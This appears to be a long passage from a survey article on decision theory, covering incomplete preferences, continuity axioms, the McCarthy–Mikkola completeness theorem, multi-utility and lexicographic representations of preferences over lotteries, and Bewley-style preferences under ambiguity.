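Because the demanding rule requires a lead on both scores, it adds some less typical gaps. For example, any sweetening of the gamble at 0.6 raises both of its scores and makes it better than music, so the gap between them lacks one of the marks of mildness.

Both rules occur in the literature. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, describe a model of choice under uncertainty that uses a set of probability distributions instead of the two scores. In that model, a preference that meets the demanding rule would hold despite small errors in how both options are specified.

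### McCarthy and Mikkola's theorem

The agent can change its rule to satisfy either the Archimedean condition or mixture continuity, but not both. McCarthy and Mikkola prove a general version of this result for agents whose preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy Independence.

1. Any two of these imply the third: mixture continuity, the Archimedean condition, and the claim that comparability is an equivalence relation.
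2. If the agent has at least one strict preference, any two of these imply the third: mixture continuity, the strengthened Archimedean condition, and Completeness.

Every option is comparable with itself, and if x is comparable with y, then y is comparable with x. So comparability is an equivalence relation if it is also transitive, meaning that x is comparable with z whenever x is comparable with y and y with z.

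Requiring comparability to be transitive rules out mild gaps. The best outcome is better than both law and music, so each is comparable with it, and transitivity then makes law and music comparable with each other. In general, the requirement implies that no option is better than both of two incomparable options, or worse than both, but every mild gap has options of each kind. McCarthy and Mikkola call the requirement demanding because a person who finds two alternatives hard to compare can usually think of something clearly superior to both.

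### Why preference has to stop at indifference

The proof is easier to follow in terms of shifts of probability. The shift from y to x is the list of changes in probability, x − y, that turns lottery y into lottery x. Under Independence, an agent's preference between two lotteries depends only on the direction of the shift between them, not on its size or starting point.

Suppose x − y = λ(x′ − y′) for some positive λ, and let α = 1/(1+λ). Then αx + (1−α)y′ and αy + (1−α)x′ are the same lottery. If x′ ≽ y′, then αy + (1−α)x′ ≽ αy + (1−α)y′ by Independence. Since the left side equals αx + (1−α)y′, we have αx + (1−α)y′ ≽ αy + (1−α)y′. Removing the common component (1−α)y′, again by Independence, gives x ≽ y.

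We can therefore call a shift an improvement if it leads to something strictly better, neutral if it leads to something exactly as good, and a worsening if it leads to something strictly worse. The remaining shifts cross a gap, leading to something that is neither better, worse, nor exactly as good. Adding an improvement or a neutral shift to an improvement gives an improvement.

Now assume the Archimedean condition and mixture continuity, which both carry over to shifts. For any two improvements c and d, subtracting more and more of c from d gives the shift d − tc as t rises from 0.

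- At first the shift is still an improvement, by the Archimedean condition.
- At some point it must stop being one. If d − tc were an improvement for every t, then so would be (1/t)d − c, which is the same shift on a smaller scale. As t grows, this approaches −c, so by mixture continuity −c would be an improvement or neutral. But −c undoes an improvement, so it is a worsening.
- Let T be the stopping point. For every t below T the shift is an improvement, so by mixture continuity d − Tc is an improvement or neutral.
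- If d − Tc were an improvement, the Archimedean condition would allow us to subtract a little more of c and still have an improvement. Then T would not be the stopping point. So d − Tc is neutral.

So d is exactly as good as T times c. Since c and d were any two improvements, all improvements lie on a single scale and, apart from neutral shifts, differ only in size.

In the career example, let c be the shift from the worst outcome to the best, and d the shift from music to the best. Then d − tc is the shift from music to a gamble with a 1−t chance of the best outcome. This shift stops being an improvement at t = 0.4, where the gamble has p = 0.6. If both conditions held, the agent would be indifferent at that point. But the gamble is 0.2 higher than music on the first score and equal on the second. The lenient rule counts this as an improvement, which contradicts the last step, while the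 demanding rule counts it as a gap, which contradicts the step before.

The first part of the theorem follows quickly. If x and y are comparable, the shift between them is some multiple of c, positive, negative or zero, plus a neutral shift. The same goes for y and z if they are comparable. Adding the two shifts gives another multiple of c plus a neutral shift, so x and z are comparable too. (An agent with no strict preferences has no c, but for that agent comparability is just indifference, which carries over by Transitivity.)

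For the second part, take any lotteries x and y, and let w be the shift between them. By the strengthened Archimedean condition, c + εw is an improvement for some small ε > 0, so it is a positive multiple of c plus a neutral shift. Subtracting c and dividing by ε shows that w is also a multiple of c plus a neutral shift, so x and y are comparable. Since x and y were arbitrary, Completeness holds.

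The other directions of the theorem mostly reflect how Completeness links the two kinds of condition. If every pair is comparable, the mixtures that are not at least as good as y are just those strictly worse than y. The set of weakly preferred mixtures is therefore closed exactly when the set of strictly worse ones is open, meaning that it contains none of its boundary points. Gerasimou (2013), in *On continuity of incomplete preferences*, likewise reports that closed and open definitions of continuity are equivalent for complete preferences but can differ without Completeness.

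### The gaps that survive

The first part of the theorem allows some incompleteness. McCarthy and Mikkola's example uses points in the plane, with x ≽ y if and only if x₁ ≥ y₁ and x₂ = y₂. The agent compares two points only if they lie on the same horizontal line, and then prefers the one further to the right. Comparability is an equivalence relation here because lying on the same horizontal line is transitive. The Archimedean condition holds because its premise, x ≻ y ≻ z, puts all three points on one line. Mixture continuity holds too.

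The strengthened Archimedean condition fails because the agent prefers (1, 0) to (0, 0), but mixing (1, 0) with any chance of (0, 1) gives a point off the line, which is incomparable with (0, 0). Similarly, an agent might compare two lotteries over outcomes a, b and c only if they give the same chance of c, and then prefer the one with the larger chance of a.

These gaps are the opposite of mild because no sweetening or souring closes them. Every option better or worse than a given point is on the same line as that point. For preferences over a whole vector space, McCarthy and Mikkola show that any gaps compatible with the two conditions take this form. The space splits into two components, and the agent can compare two options exactly when their second components are equal.

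If some option is at least as good as every other, it is a common upper bound for every pair. So if options that share an upper bound are always comparable, no incomparable pairs remain. The agent choosing a career has a best outcome, so the ordinary Archimedean condition and mixture continuity are enough to imply Completeness for its preferences.

The second part must assume at least one strict preference. An agent that weakly prefers each option to itself and makes no other comparisons satisfies all three continuity conditions but has a gap between every two options. Uyanik and Khan point out that a published theorem on representing preferences is false because it omits this assumption. They find another that is false because it omits the open-set condition. Their counterexample to that theorem is the lenient rule, the usual ordering of points in the plane by both coordinates.

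### From Aumann to Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık

Parts of this result are much older. McCarthy and Mikkola credit Aumann with claiming, without proof, in 1962 that mixture continuity and the strengthened Archimedean condition make comparability an equivalence relation. They say this observation seems to have been overlooked. Aumann's own theory used a continuity condition weaker than either the Archimedean condition or mixture continuity, and it was too weak for one of his theorems. He repaired the theorem in a 1964 correction by adopting either of two stronger forms of the condition.

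Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved a completeness result that does not involve lotteries or Independence. Suppose the space of options is connected, which means that only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. Suppose also that an agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive, and that at least one of them is strict. If, for each option, the set of options at least as good and the set of options at most as good are closed, while the sets of strictly better and strictly worse options are open, then the agent's preferences are complete.

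Giarlotta and Watson separate the proof into two ideas, one about order and one about the space. Suppose x ≻ y, and let S be the set of options that are strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" would not enlarge S, since anything exactly as good as y is strictly worse than x, and anything exactly as good as x is strictly better than y. So S is both open and closed. Since S isn't empty and the space is connected, S is the whole space.

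Now suppose v ∥ w, and consider the set of options strictly worse than both. An option weakly worse than both can't be exactly as good as either, because v and w would then be comparable. This set is therefore also both open and closed, and since it excludes v, it must be empty. The same reasoning shows that no option is strictly better than both.

The two ideas together rule out the gap. The first implies that v is strictly better than y or strictly worse than x. If v ≻ y, applying the first idea to v and y shows that w is strictly better than y or strictly worse than v. If w is better than y, then y is worse than both v and w, which the second idea excludes. If w is worse than v, the two are comparable, so there is no gap. The argument is the same if v is worse than x.

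In *Continuity and Completeness under Risk*, Dubra (2010) proved a version of Schmeidler's theorem for expected utility. He showed that, for preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes that satisfy Independence, any two of Herstein and Milnor's closed-set axiom, the strengthened Archimedean condition and Completeness imply the third. The continuity conditions for lotteries concern only lines of mixtures, while Schmeidler's concern the whole space. Dubra showed that, under Independence, sets that are closed (or open) along every line are also closed (or open) in the whole space, and then applied Schmeidler's theorem. His argument requires finitely many outcomes. McCarthy and Mikkola's algebraic proof removes this restriction, so their theorem also covers lotteries over infinitely many outcomes and gambles on events without given probabilities.

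Galaabaatar, Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Completeness and Transitivity of Preferences on Mixture Sets*, dropped Independence and, in place of full Transitivity, required only transitive indifference, PI-transitivity and IP-transitivity. Van Hees and colleagues identified the last two as the principles behind small improvement and deterioration arguments. If an agent has at least one strict preference and satisfies these three conditions, mixture continuity and an Archimedean condition covering incomparable options, then its preferences are complete and transitive.

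Gaps can violate continuity in two ways, which Galaabaatar and colleagues call fragility (a concept from Gerasimou) and flimsiness (from earlier work by Khan and Uyanık). A preference relation is fragile if some strict preference has gaps arbitrarily close to it, and flimsy if some gap has comparable pairs arbitrarily close to it. At p = 0.6, the agent's preferences are fragile on the lenient rule and flimsy on the demanding one. Galaabaatar and colleagues prove that incomplete, transitive preferences with at least one strict preference are fragile if they satisfy mixture continuity, and flimsy if they instead satisfy the strengthened Archimedean condition and a technical restriction that Independence guarantees.

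### Which assumption to give up

McCarthy and Mikkola want their theorem to count as an impossibility result because it derives completeness, a widely criticized axiom, from assumptions that few people question. Kenneth Arrow, whom Uyanik and Khan quote, described continuity in 1966 as "the harmless simplification almost inevitable in the formalization of any real-life problem". That is fair when preferences are already assumed to be complete, but otherwise assuming two forms of continuity together can rule out incompleteness.

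Nearly every theory that represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions keeps only one of the two conditions. Which one to keep is less clear. Galaabaatar and colleagues quote Aumann's view that the two are "equally plausible", and McCarthy and Mikkola agree that nothing favours either in the abstract. They suggest looking at what the preferences mean in a particular application, or developing both theories side by side to see how much depends on the choice.

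In the career example, the lenient rule seems better if the scores for security and creative freedom are exact. The gamble at 0.6 offers as much freedom as music and more security, so it would be odd not to prefer it. If the scores are rough estimates, a tie on freedom means little, and an agent might reasonably require an option to score higher on both before preferring it.

Neither violation is very troubling in this example. The standard worry about violating an Archimedean condition is that the agent must treat some outcome as infinitely bad, or rank one value above another lexicographically. The lenient agent resembles these cases in that a gain in security alone never makes up for a loss of freedom, however small. But the agent then has a gap between the two options, rather than a preference for the one with more freedom. And its strict preferences are fragile only if there is a tie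 on one of the scores. For example, it prefers a gamble at 0.7 to music, and still does with an added 10% chance of the worst outcome.

Another response is to change how weak and strict preference are related. Karni (2011), in *Continuity, completeness and the definition of weak preferences*, reports that a definition from his work with Galaabaatar allows preferences to be incomplete while preserving all the continuity properties of complete preferences. The definition starts from strict preference and counts x as weakly preferred to y if everything strictly preferred to x is also strictly preferred to y.

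Suppose the two-score agent uses the demanding rule for strict preference and this definition for weak preference. Any option that beats the gamble at 0.6 must have both scores above 0.6, so it also beats music. The agent therefore weakly prefers that gamble to music, as mixture continuity requires. Its strict preferences still satisfy the Archimedean conditions, and law and music remain incomparable.

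This escapes the theorem by giving up one of its background definitions, that a strict preference is a weak preference that doesn't hold in reverse. The agent weakly prefers the gamble to music but not music to the gamble, and yet doesn't strictly prefer the gamble. That is a fifth relation, in addition to the four in the standard scheme. It makes sense if strict preference is supposed to have a margin for error, but someone who wants it to mean only "at least as good, and not the other way round" still faces the same dilemma at 0.6.

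Rejecting Independence, which McCarthy and Mikkola mention as a possible reaction, is not enough to allow mild incompleteness. The Allais cases give people other reasons to reject the axiom, but Schmeidler's theorem never uses it, and Galaabaatar and colleagues derive Completeness without it. They also describe a 2015 result by Karni and Zvi Safra, who replaced Independence in Dubra's theorem with weaker conditions such as betweenness and still derived Completeness. One would also have to reject one of the continuity conditions in these theorems, or a good deal of Transitivity.

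One could instead accept Completeness on the strength of the theorem. McCarthy and Mikkola allow that the case for both continuity conditions might be strong enough in some settings to support a new argument for the axiom. The argument is valid, but its premises are hard to justify. Galaabaatar and colleagues describe both conditions as "empirically non-falsifiable in principle". No finite record of choices could show whether an agent starts to prefer the gamble to music at exactly 0.6 or only just above it. People are also unlikely to have firm judgments about such a boundary. The gap covers every probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and a person who has thought about law and music can be much more confident that some such gap exists than about what happens at its endpoints.

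## Representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions

An agent with mild gaps can satisfy mixture continuity, Transitivity and Independence if it gives up the Archimedean condition. A set of utility functions then represents its preferences, much as a single function does in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The two scores for careers are one such set.

### Aumann's one-way utility

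In 1962, Aumann kept a single utility function and required less of it. He looked for a function u such that, for all lotteries x and y:

- if x ≻ y, then x has a higher expected utility than y;
- if x ∼ y, then x and y have the same expected utility.

The converses need not hold, so x can have a higher expected utility than y even if there is a gap between them. In *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, Evren (2012) calls such a function an Aumann utility. In *Bounded One-Way Expected Utility*, Fishburn (1975) required only the condition on strict preferences. An agent can meet this condition even if its preferences are not transitive, provided they contain no cycles.

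In the career example, any weighted average of the two scores is an Aumann utility if both weights are positive. The plain average is 0.5 for law, 0.45 for teaching and 0.51 for law⁺, the version of law with 0.01 added to both scores. The agent prefers law⁺ to law but has no preference between law and teaching, although the averages of law and teaching are further apart. So we can't tell from the averages which differences reflect preferences. An agent with complete preferences who maximizes the average has the same utility function but prefers law to teaching.

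An Aumann utility can still identify an option the agent could choose. An option with the highest expected utility is always maximal, because any option strictly preferred to it would have a higher expected utility. But maximizing the average can miss other maximal options, such as teaching in the choice between the three careers. Evren points out that economists who study indecision often need all the options an agent might choose, for instance to explain why the agent's choices look partly random.

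### The multi-utility theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had hinted at a fuller representation when they wrote that a theory without Completeness would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they thought it less satisfactory and did not develop it. Aumann guessed at what they meant but could not see how to work it out. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells worked it out in a 1998 working paper, and *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) gave the version that most later authors use.

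For lotteries over finitely many outcomes, the theorem is this. An agent's preferences are reflexive and transitive and satisfy Independence and mixture continuity if and only if there is a non-empty set U of functions from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all lotteries x and y,

x ≽ y if and only if Σ x(o)u(o) ≥ Σ y(o)u(o) for every u in U.

As on the lenient rule, the agent strictly prefers x to y if x is also higher on at least one function, and there is a gap between them if x is higher on one function and y is higher on another. If the agent's preferences also satisfy Completeness, one function is enough, and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

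Dubra and colleagues assume only the half of Independence that goes from unmixed lotteries to mixed ones, which was too weak for the original theorem. This suffices because their continuity condition is stronger: if xₙ ≽ yₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to x and y, then x ≽ y. To recover the other half, suppose that ½x + ½z ≽ ½y + ½z. Mixing both sides with a 1/3 chance of x gives one preference, and mixing the original two sides with a 1/3 chance of y gives another. By transitivity, these imply ⅔x + ⅓z ≽ ⅔y + ⅓z. Repeating the step with suitable chances raises the weight on x and y to 4/5, then 8/9, and so on towards 1. By continuity, x ≽ y.

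### The cone of preferred shifts

Like the proof of McCarthy and Mikkola's continuity theorem, the proof of this one relies on the fact that, under Independence, only the direction of the shift x − y matters to whether x ≽ y. Let C be the set of all positive multiples of shifts x − y for which x ≽ y. This set has three properties:

- It is a cone: any positive multiple of a shift in C is also in C.
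- It is convex: by Independence and Transitivity, the sum of two shifts in C is in C.
- It is closed: by mixture continuity, C contains its boundary.

Each utility function assigns every shift a number, the change in expected utility that the shift produces. Unless the function is constant, the shifts that do not lower expected utility form a half-space, which consists of a flat boundary through the zero shift and everything on one side of it. A utility function can belong to the representing set only if its half-space contains all of C, since otherwise some shift that the agent weakly prefers would lower expected utility.

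Now suppose the agent does not weakly prefer x to y, so x − y lies outside C. Because C is closed and convex, a flat boundary can separate it from x − y, and because C is a cone, this boundary can pass through the zero shift. The boundary gives a utility function for which no shift in C lowers expected utility, but the shift from y to x does lower it. So C is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it, and the corresponding utility functions represent the agent's preferences.

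With three outcomes, we can draw the cone C in a plane. We use the best outcome, the worst outcome and music, which scores (0.4, 0.6). A shift adds b to the probability of the best outcome and m to the probability of music, and it subtracts b + m from the probability of the worst outcome. It changes the first score by b + 0.4m and the second by b + 0.6m, so C is the wedge where neither change is negative. One edge is the direction from music to the gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, which raises the first score and leaves the second unchanged. The other edge is the direction from the gamble with a 0.4 chance to music, which raises the second score and leaves the first unchanged. The shift from music to the gamble with a 0.5 chance lies outside the wedge because it lowers the second score by 0.1, and the reverse shift lies outside because it lowers the first score by 0.1.

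### How far the preferences fix the set

Suppose we add the average of the two scores to the set as a third utility function, on which music has a utility of 0.5. A shift that lowers neither score can't lower their average, so the new half-plane contains the whole wedge. The intersection and the preferences therefore stay the same. This is true of every weighted average, so we can add functions on which music has any utility from 0.4 to 0.6. A function on which it has a utility of 0.3 would change the preferences.

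Dubra and colleagues prove that the set is otherwise nearly unique. Two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same closed convex cone of functions once we add all the constant functions to each. When each set contains a single function, this leaves only the usual freedom to choose a zero and a unit. If every function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, and the agent strictly prefers the best to the worst, the condition is simply that the two sets become identical when we add to each all weighted averages of its members and all limits of these averages.

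In the career example, the largest set on this scale contains every weighted average, and the smallest contains only the two scores. Sometimes no finite set can represent the preferences. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) gives an example with only four outcomes in which the utility functions form a disc. No point on the rim of a disc is an average of other points in it, so the corresponding cone has a round surface that finitely many half-spaces can't reproduce.

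### When every inequality must be strict

Evren proves a representation theorem for the demanding rule, on which the agent strictly prefers an option only if both its scores are higher. He starts from a strict preference that is transitive, never holds between a lottery and itself, and satisfies Independence. He replaces mixture continuity with the requirement that, for each lottery, the set of strictly better lotteries and the set of strictly worse ones be open. If there is at least one strict preference, these conditions hold if and only if there is a compact set of utility functions (closed and bounded, when there are finitely many outcomes) such that x ≻ y exactly when x has a higher expected utility on every function. With a further condition on indifference, x ∼ y exactly when x and y have equal expected utility on every function. Galaabaatar and Karni independently proved a finite-dimensional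 version for strict preference.

This version makes it easier to work out what the agent might choose, because every function in the set is an Aumann utility. The lenient rule doesn't guarantee this. Music and the gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome have the same second score, so someone who maximized that score alone might pick music, even though the agent strictly prefers the gamble. Evren shows more generally that if a compact set represents preferences in the lenient way and every function in it respects strict preference, then the preferences are either complete or contain no strict preference at all.

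On the demanding rule, we can also find every maximal option by maximizing one function at a time, provided that the set of functions includes all weighted averages and the agent can choose any mixture of the options. The choice between law, music and teaching shows why the mixtures are needed. Teaching is maximal among the three, but it never has the highest weighted average, because it always averages 0.45 and either law or music averages at least 0.5. If the agent can also toss a fair coin between law and music, the coin toss scores (0.5, 0.5), so the agent strictly prefers it to teaching, and teaching is no longer maximal.

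The agent prefers the coin toss to teaching even though it prefers neither law nor music to teaching. Some philosophers count this pattern against Independence. A model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti represents preferences by intervals of utility instead of a set of functions. Evren notes that their model excludes this pattern, so it can't describe the two-score agent.

Evren concedes that his agent does not always prefer an option that scores higher on some functions and lower on none. He regards this as an acceptable drawback if the representation is a tool for analysis and not a normative claim. It is harder to accept in an account of what rationality requires, at least when the scores are exact.

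### Infinitely many outcomes

A convex cone that is closed along every line is closed if the space has finitely many dimensions, but may not be if it has uncountably many. A shift can then lie outside the cone even though every half-space that contains the cone also contains the shift. Such a shift does not lower expected utility under any utility function that fits the agent's preferences, yet the agent does not weakly prefer it, so no set of utility functions can represent those preferences.

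McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, show that any preferences with a multi-utility representation satisfy mixture continuity. For preferences that satisfy Independence, the converse holds when the space of lotteries has countable dimension, but every space of uncountable dimension has a counterexample. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, shows that countability also matters under a stronger continuity condition. For lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, a representation always exists if the set of all prizes is countable, but can fail to exist if it is uncountable.

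Dubra and colleagues avoid the problem when the prizes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million. Their continuity condition treats two lotteries as close if their prizes are close, so $100 for certain is close to $100.01 for certain. This makes the condition strong enough to ensure that the cone is properly closed. They left open whether a weaker condition would be enough. McCarthy and colleagues show that mixture continuity alone is not enough when there are infinitely many prizes.

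McCarthy and colleagues also propose a condition, countable domination, that does not refer to closeness. Say that x ≽ y dominates s ≽ t if αx + (1−α)t ≽ αy + (1−α)s for some α strictly between 0 and 1. Roughly, this means that s is better than t by at most some finite multiple of the amount by which x is better than y. Countable domination holds if there is a countable list of weak preferences such that every weak preference is dominated by one on the list. Together, countable domination, Independence and mixture continuity guarantee a multi-utility representation.

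In their example, an agent has a separate score for each member of some set S, and each option has only finitely many nonzero scores. The agent weakly prefers one option to another if none of its scores is lower. If S is finite, a preference for an option that is higher on every score dominates all the others. If S is countably infinite, no single preference does, because each involves only finitely many scores, but a countable list of preferences is enough. If S is uncountable, a countable list is not enough.

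Shapley and Baucells assumed a condition equivalent to having a single preference that dominates all the others. Dubra and colleagues objected that they stated this condition in terms of the cone's interior, which made it hard to see what axiom about preference would support it. Countable domination is weaker and concerns preferences directly, which largely answers the objection. But it isn't necessary for a representation, and McCarthy and colleagues know of no interesting condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

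### Unsettled beliefs

So far, the agent has known the probabilities but been unsettled about how good the outcomes are. In Truman Bewley's 1986 theory, the agent is unsettled about the probabilities instead. It has a single utility function u but a set P of probability distributions over states of the world, such as rain and no rain. Its options are acts, each of which assigns a lottery to every state. It weakly prefers act f to act g if and only if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every distribution in P.

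Suppose a bet gives the best outcome if it rains and the worst otherwise, and the agent's probabilities of rain run from 0.3 to 0.6. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, the bet's expected utility equals the probability of rain. The agent prefers the bet to a known 0.25 chance of the best outcome, and prefers a known 0.65 chance to the bet. The agent does not rank the bet against known chances between 0.3 and 0.6. This gap is mild, like the one between music and gambles on the best outcome.

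Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper studied the opposite rule in 2011. Their agent weakly prefers f to g if f has at least as high an expected utility as g under at least one distribution in P. These "justifiable" preferences are complete, but they violate Transitivity. The agent is indifferent between the bet and a known 0.4 chance, and between the bet and a known 0.5 chance, but it prefers the 0.5 chance to the 0.4 chance. Someone who denied that gaps exist could use the same kind of ranking to explain small improvement cases.

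Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, study a class of preferences that includes both kinds. They imagine an agent with several selves, each with its own set of probabilities. Each self applies Bewley's rule, and the agent weakly prefers an act if at least one self does. Completeness holds for options that involve no unknown probabilities. Transitivity is guaranteed only if, in one of the two comparisons, one act is at least as good as the other in every state.

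How such an agent behaves depends on how far its selves disagree:

- If their probabilities of rain are 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.6, the agent has a gap between the bet and any known chance strictly between 0.4 and 0.5.
- If they are 0.2 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.7, the agent weakly prefers a known 0.3 chance to the bet (by the first self) and the bet to a known 0.6 chance (by the second), although the 0.6 chance is plainly better than the 0.3 chance.

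Nakamura and Yanagita propose a weakened transitivity axiom that excludes the second result: if a known lottery x is weakly preferred to an act, and that act to a known lottery y, then x ≽ y. They also define a dual test, which an act passes if every self has at least one probability that supports it. Within their class, preferences satisfy Completeness exactly when some collection of selves represents them by requiring an act to pass at least one of the two tests. Such preferences satisfy the weakened transitivity axiom exactly when some collection represents them by requiring an act to pass both.

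In the first example, accepting either test replaces the gap with indifference, so the bet is exactly as good as a known 0.4 chance and also exactly as good as a known 0.5 chance. The agent's preferences now satisfy Completeness but no longer satisfy Transitivity. In the second example, requiring both tests replaces the inconsistent preferences with a gap between 0.3 and 0.6. Preferences that satisfy both axioms can be represented by averaging the margins on the two tests. In both examples, averaging makes the bet exactly as good as a known 0.45 chance.

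### Pairs of probabilities and utilities

An agent can be unsettled about both probabilities and utilities. Suppose it can start a career in music only if a new concert hall opens, and otherwise gets the worst outcome. It is torn between thinking that the hall will probably stay closed but the career would be wonderful, and thinking that the hall will probably open but the career would be disappointing.

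| View | Probability that the hall opens | Utility of music | Expected utility of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful but keen | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Confident but cool | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Each column averaged separately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both of the agent's probability-utility pairs favour the plan over a known 0.1 chance of the best outcome, so the agent prefers the plan. If the agent combined either probability with either utility, this preference would disappear, since the low probability and the low utility together give the plan a value of only 0.04. Separate sets of probabilities and utilities therefore lose information about which probability goes with which utility.

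On both views, a known 0.2 chance of the best outcome is better than the plan, but averaging their probabilities and utilities separately makes the plan better. Preserving the preferences the views share requires averaging the products of probability and utility instead. This gives music an expected utility of 0.16 in the state where the hall opens and 0.34 in the state where it doesn't. Each state now has a probability of 0.5, so music has a utility of 0.32 if the hall opens and 0.68 if it doesn't. Adding this function to the set leaves the preferences unchanged, but the function isn't a probability paired with a single utility for music.

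Nau (2006) explains the resulting difficulty in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane had already represented incomplete preferences by sets of probability-utility pairs. They pointed out that these sets are usually not convex and may not even be connected, so the argument that separates a cone from a point outside it is hard to apply. In the concert hall example, no average strictly between the two views is a probability-utility pair, so the set consists of two isolated points.

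Nau assumes finitely many states and outcomes, and first allows the utility of an outcome to depend on the state. The set of functions representing the agent's preferences is then closed and convex, and the cone argument works as before. The usual axiom of state-independence, which requires preferences between known lotteries to be the same in every state that is not practically impossible, guarantees only that at least one function in the set is a genuine pair. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences by pairs alone.

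Even then, the probabilities may not be the agent's real degrees of belief. As Nau notes, an agent that cares more about what happens if the hall opens can have the same preferences as one that thinks the hall is more likely to open. This problem also affects complete preferences.

### What the set describes

Each utility function can be interpreted as a set of values that the agent holds, or as a member of a committee. The multi-utility theorem has the same form as Pareto dominance, the standard unanimity rule in economics, under which one policy is better than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008) studies coalitions whose preferences can be incomplete even though each member's preferences are complete.

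Danan and colleagues show how a committee with incomplete preferences could complete them. Suppose each member has a single utility function, and the committee weakly prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do. Then every utility function in the committee's set is a weighted sum of the members' functions, with no negative weights, plus a constant. If the committee agrees on one set of weights, its preferences are complete. If it allows more than one, it may be unable to rank some lotteries, and its preferences are least complete when it ranks lotteries only by unanimous agreement.

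But an agent's preferences don't reveal who is on its committee. Suppose one member scores options by security and another by creative freedom. Adding a third member who averages their scores leaves the committee's unanimous preferences unchanged. The theorem therefore can't justify counting two sets of values rather than three, though evidence about how the agent deliberates might.

Evren calls his theorem a multi-self representation because, on the demanding rule, each function describes a way the agent might choose. He compares the lenient agent to a coalition that respects unanimity, because a single member's utility function may not be enough to identify an acceptable choice. In Leonetti's interpretation, the agent is unsure about its future tastes, and each function represents tastes it may come to have. Danan and colleagues mention a case in which the agent's preferences are complete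 and the set describes an observer's ignorance of them.

Zaffalon and Miranda (2015), in *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences*, treat the cone as basic and derive the set of utility functions from it. For gambles on unknown states, they show that a cone of preferred shifts is equivalent to a set of gambles the agent would accept, if there is a worst option. Their approach fits the uniqueness result well, since the preferences determine the cone exactly but determine the set of utility functions only up to averages and limits.

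The more literal readings need support beyond the theorem. If the utility functions belong to real subagents rather than merely describing a cone, the subagents could bargain with one another and fill some of the gaps in the agent's preferences, which could affect what the agent does.

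## Preferences that violate Continuity

The agent with two scores violates Continuity because its strict preferences can end abruptly at the edge of a gap, as its preference for the gamble at 0.6 over music does on the lenient rule. An agent without gaps can also violate the axiom if it ranks one good above another lexicographically, so that the lower good matters only when two options are equal on the higher one. For this agent, a tiny chance of the higher good outweighs any amount of the lower. Most of the debate about Continuity concerns lexicographic preferences, and it often has little bearing on gaps.

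### Survival first, money second

Take Levin's three outcomes: ten dollars, nothing and death. Suppose an agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of survival. If two lotteries tie on survival, it prefers the one with the higher expected payment, and if they tie on that too, it is indifferent.

| Option | Chance of survival | Expected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Ten dollars | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |
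| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Ten dollars with probability p, otherwise death | p | 10p |

The indifference form of Continuity requires some probability p of winning the ten dollars at which the gamble is as good as getting nothing. If p is 1, the gamble is just ten dollars, which is better than nothing, but at any lower p, even 0.999999999, the gamble is worse than nothing because it carries a risk of death. So no p meets this requirement, even if the prize is a billion dollars. The Archimedean condition fails too, because any chance of death, however small, reverses the preference for ten dollars over nothing.

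Mixture continuity also fails. Suppose two lotteries each carry a 1/2 chance of death, and only one pays survivors ten dollars. The agent prefers the one that pays, but any reduction in the other lottery's risk of death reverses this preference.

Yet the agent's preferences are complete. Any two lotteries either differ in their chance of survival, have the same chance of survival but differ in expected dollars, or tie on both, and the rule covers all three cases.

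Denti's calibration proof fails for the two agents for different reasons. In that proof, the weights that make a mixture at least as good as an option must overlap with those that make it at most as good, because both sets are closed and together they cover every weight. For the survival-first agent, one set contains only the weight 1 and the other contains every weight below 1. Together they cover every weight, but they do not overlap because the second set is not closed: it lacks its boundary point, 1. For the two-score agent on the lenient rule, both sets are closed, but they do not cover the weights between 0.4 and 0.6.

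In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) propose preferences like the survival-first agent's for artificial agents with a critical safety requirement. Under their "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with some chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If the other axioms hold, and Continuity still holds among lotteries without that outcome, two utilities are enough to represent the agent's preferences, with the second used only to break ties in the first.

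### Utilities in a list

Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that, with finitely many outcomes, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and Independence if and only if a finite list of utility functions represents them. The agent compares two lotteries by their expected utility on the first function, moves to the second if they tie, and so on down the list. If the preferences also satisfy Continuity, one function is enough, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

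The proof can use shifts of probability, as the proof of the multi-utility theorem did. When preferences are complete, every shift from one lottery to another is an improvement, a worsening or neutral. If there are any improvements, a flat boundary through the zero shift separates them from the worsenings, and every shift strictly on the better side is an improvement. This boundary gives the first utility function. Shifts on the boundary don't change that function's expected value, but some may still be improvements. If so, a second boundary divides the shifts on the first, and the process continues until only neutral shifts remain. Each step reduces the dimension by one, so n outcomes require at most n − 1 utility functions. The survival-first agent has three outcomes and needs two utility functions, the maximum.

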